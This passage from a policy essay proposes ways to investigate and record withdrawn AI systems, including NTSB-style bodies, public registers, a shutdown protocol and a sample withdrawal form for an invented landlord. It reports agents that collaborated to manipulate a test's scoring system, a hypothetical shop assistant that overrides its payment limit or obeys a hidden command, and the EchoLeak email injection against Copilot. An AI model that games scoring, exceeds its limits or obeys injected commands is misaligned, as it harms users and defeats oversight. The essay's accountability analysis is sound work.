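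The inquiry was still worthwhile because its findings went beyond the early reports, which described models trying to get a good score on a test. The investigators found large numbers of agents working together, which kept trying to understand and manipulate the scoring system after they had the answers. Engineers who relied on the early reports might have settled for a stronger sandbox. Cotra argues that strengthening sandboxes would be a "losing battle" unless developers also change what the models are trying to do.

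Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, want a federal body to do this work instead. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they would model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand records and testimony. The AI body would act only after clearly defined triggers, hire outside experts and keep some commercial information confidential. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley has sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for its records. A senator can press a company for answers but has no laboratory for rerunning a model. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a bill that would license private verifiers to monitor the most powerful models and report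 to the government at least twice a year.

Any of these bodies would spend its time on dramatic cases. To learn about ordinary withdrawals, an investigator could also pick a few dozen at random each year, as the auditors of registered pilots would.

### Public registers and 38 school programs

Some governments already list the AI systems they use, and these lists could also record how each system's use ended. The Dutch Algorithm Register partly does this, because it keeps entries for systems that are no longer in use. For example, it still lists Amsterdam's Smart Check and a tool that estimated the risk of damage from digging work, both marked "Out of use". But the Smart Check entry gives no results and leaves the start date field empty, so a researcher who downloaded only the standard fields could not calculate how long the pilot lasted.

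US federal agencies have published inventories of their AI uses since a 2020 executive order. They can mark a use as "retired", but that label covers both tools that worked for years and tools that failed within a month. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), guidance that builds on NIST's, suggests recording known problems, the underlying model and its version, and who oversees the system. It also advises organisations that shut a system down to consider which other systems depend on it and whether users have become emotionally attached to it, as many did to GPT-4o. Inventories would be far more useful to researchers if they included these details and the reason for each retirement.

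Withdrawals by New York City's public schools show why a database should record a reason for each system. In October 2026 the schools withdrew more than 38 programs with AI components. A month earlier the city had announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The timing suggests that many of the programs were withdrawn because of a general policy rather than faults of their own. Counting every withdrawal as a failure could therefore make AI in schools look much worse than it was, but recording only a single policy change could hide a program that had been giving children wrong answers. AI may also have been a small feature of some programs that schools used mainly for something else.

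### What to keep from a withdrawn system

The stated reason for withdrawing a system is only as reliable as the evidence for it. Ezell and colleagues describe the information investigators need to explain an incident involving an AI agent. They divide possible causes into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as a misleading web page or a faulty tool; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks, misunderstands or wrongly weighs something. They use the term "cognitive" without assuming that agents think like people.

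Take the earlier case of the online shop's assistant that pays £400 although its limit is £50. Each possible cause would leave a different trace:

| Possible cause | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| An update removed the limit from the standing instructions | The instructions and a log of changes |
| The customer's message contained a hidden command to ignore the limit | The full message |
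| The payment tool read "40.0" as "400" | The tool's version and its record of the request |
| The assistant had the limit but decided that this customer deserved more | Its written reasoning, though this may not reflect what actually drove the decision |

Each case would need a different repair, and a public report that the assistant "paid too much" would not help the shop choose the right one. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email containing a hidden command. Microsoft fixed it, but outsiders could not tell from the public notices whether the assistant had failed to recognise the command or had recognised it and followed it anyway.

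One proposal is to keep two layers of records. An incident report would list the exact model version and the tools involved, and include logs without sensitive details. The developer would keep the complete logs, a record of changes to the system and details of its training, which investigators could request. This approach also suits withdrawals, but the owner has to save the evidence before switching the system off.

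Frimpong starts at that point, with a protocol for closing a system down. It has 13 steps, which fall roughly into four stages:

1. Define what triggers the withdrawal, record the decision, and save the system's outputs, logs and intended purpose.
2. Review incidents and near misses, then check what remains in the organisation's data, routines, skills and reputation.
3. Give the people affected a way to challenge past decisions, name someone responsible for remaining risks, and repair the damage.
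4. Tell the public what happened and use the lessons in future purchases.

The second stage is the most original because it covers a withdrawn tool's lasting effects on staff as well as the old scores left in an organisation's records. After a landlord drops a tool that ranks repairs, for example, staff may keep sorting requests into its five grades, and those who joined during the pilot may never have learned to judge urgency themselves.

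The protocol lists nearly 60 kinds of evidence, more than a small charity could produce for a three-month pilot, and Frimpong has not tested it on a real shutdown. He recognises that organisations following it would write down exactly what an opponent in court would want to read. He expects that if it were voluntary, mainly organisations with the least to hide would use it. He therefore wants regulators or large buyers to require it, with legal protection for the saved logs, the incident review and the naming of a responsible person.

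### A one-page withdrawal record

A shorter form could cover the questions that outsiders most often fail to answer about withdrawn systems. Here it is for an invented landlord, Eastmere Homes, which tried out a tool for ranking repair requests:

| Question | Answer | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system? | RepairRank 2.1, which ranked requests from 1 (same day) to 5 | Everyone |
| What was the plan? | A pilot from 2 March to 31 May 2026; at least 95% of emergencies should get rank 1 | Everyone |
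| How much did people use it? | It ranked 4,200 requests, and staff checked them all | Everyone |
| How did it end? | Eastmere abandoned it on 8 May | Everyone |
| What went wrong? | It gave rank 1 to only 126 of 150 emergencies (84%) | Everyone |
| Did anyone come to harm? | Not as far as Eastmere knows; staff caught the other 24 in time | Everyone |
| What kind of failure was it? | Specification failure | Everyone |
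| What is the evidence for the cause? | The tool learned from how fast staff had answered past requests, and they had answered repeat complainers fastest. When the supplier added two earlier complaints to the 24 missed cases, 19 moved to rank 1 | Everyone, without tenants' details |
| Were there other reasons? | Checking took 210 hours | Everyone |
| Would the owner have kept it if it had cost nothing? | No | Everyone |
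| Would the owner have kept it if it had met its target? | Yes | Everyone |
| Is it in use elsewhere? | Yes, at other landlords | Regulator at once, everyone after six months |
| What remains? | Ranks in tenants' files, which the repairs manager will remove by 30 June | Everyone |
| Where are the logs? | In a sealed archive until May 2028 | Investigators |

No tenant was harmed, so the reporting laws and most incident databases would not cover the case. But a landlord who read the form would know to ask what a similar tool had been trained to predict. The two questions about keeping the tool distinguish financial reasons from behavioural ones, which a box marked "reason" rarely does. If Eastmere had answered yes to both, the cost of checking would have been at least part of the problem. The registered plan also helps check the answers, because Eastmere could not easily claim that a pilot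 that stopped three weeks early had ended on schedule.

Researchers can use the number of requests as a denominator. With 150 emergencies, the share that the tool would find is between about 77% and 89%, allowing for chance, so it almost certainly missed the 95% target. With only ten emergencies, eight of them at rank 1, the range would have been about 49% to 94%, and Eastmere could have concluded much less.

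The answer about the cause is the weakest, because the supplier ran the only test and might prefer to blame Eastmere's records rather than its own design. An outside investigator could repeat the test from the archived requests if the supplier had kept version 2.1.

### What would persuade owners to fill it in

Liability is probably the greatest obstacle. If one of the 24 tenants had been hurt, the record would be strong evidence against Eastmere. The FAA does not use a prompt, honest report as the basis for a fine, and a law could hold other regulators to the same rule while still letting an injured tenant sue. Courts could also exclude the report form from a trial but allow the original logs, so that an owner who reported a fault would be no worse off than one who stayed silent. Protection should not cover deliberate deception, so Cruise would still have been fined for its false report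 to its regulator.

Few answers on the form reveal trade secrets, though suppliers will object that they do. An answer such as "the tool learned from past response times" describes a mistake rather than a valuable method. Sensitive details could be published later, but it is safer to delay names and designs than warnings. Pilots approaching Dulles in 1974 needed to know about the misleading approach within six weeks, but they didn't need to know which airline had discovered it. Other landlords who use RepairRank also need a prompt warning, so a regulator could warn them immediately and publish the supplier's name after six months.

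Privacy limits what owners can keep as well as what they can publish. Repair requests may mention an illness or a violent partner. Eastmere could remove names from the archive and allow only investigators to access it, but an outsider might still recognise a tenant from an unusual story. A shorter storage period reduces that risk but leaves less time for anyone to check the cause.

Pooling data could protect owners and reveal patterns that none of them can see alone. If ten landlords each see one dangerous ranking, each may dismiss it as a fluke. A neutral body that received all ten could notice that nine involved tenants who had never complained before, and publish the pattern without naming a landlord. Pooling hides identities less well for rare systems, because everyone may know that only one city has tried a particular tool. It also makes it harder for the public to hold that city to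 account. Public bodies should therefore normally publish under their own names.

A single page takes little work to write if the owner has kept logs, but a lot if staff have to reconstruct events afterwards. Registration helps because the owner then knows from the start what to record.

Some owners will still misreport failures by calling a pilot an "internal test" or ticking "cost" as the reason for withdrawal when the tool was dangerous. Random audits would deter them only if the penalty were large enough. For example, if hiding a failure saves a company £10,000 and auditors check 5% of pilots, the fine would have to exceed £200,000 for hiding it to lose money on average. Doubling the audits would halve that figure. The experience of ClinicalTrials.gov suggests that the size of the fine matters little if the government never imposes it.

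Buyers can act without a new law. Starting with its next purchase, a city could refuse to pay for a pilot until the supplier agrees to registration, log storage and a published withdrawal record. The city would still have to fill in its own half of the form, including any answers that embarrass its officials.
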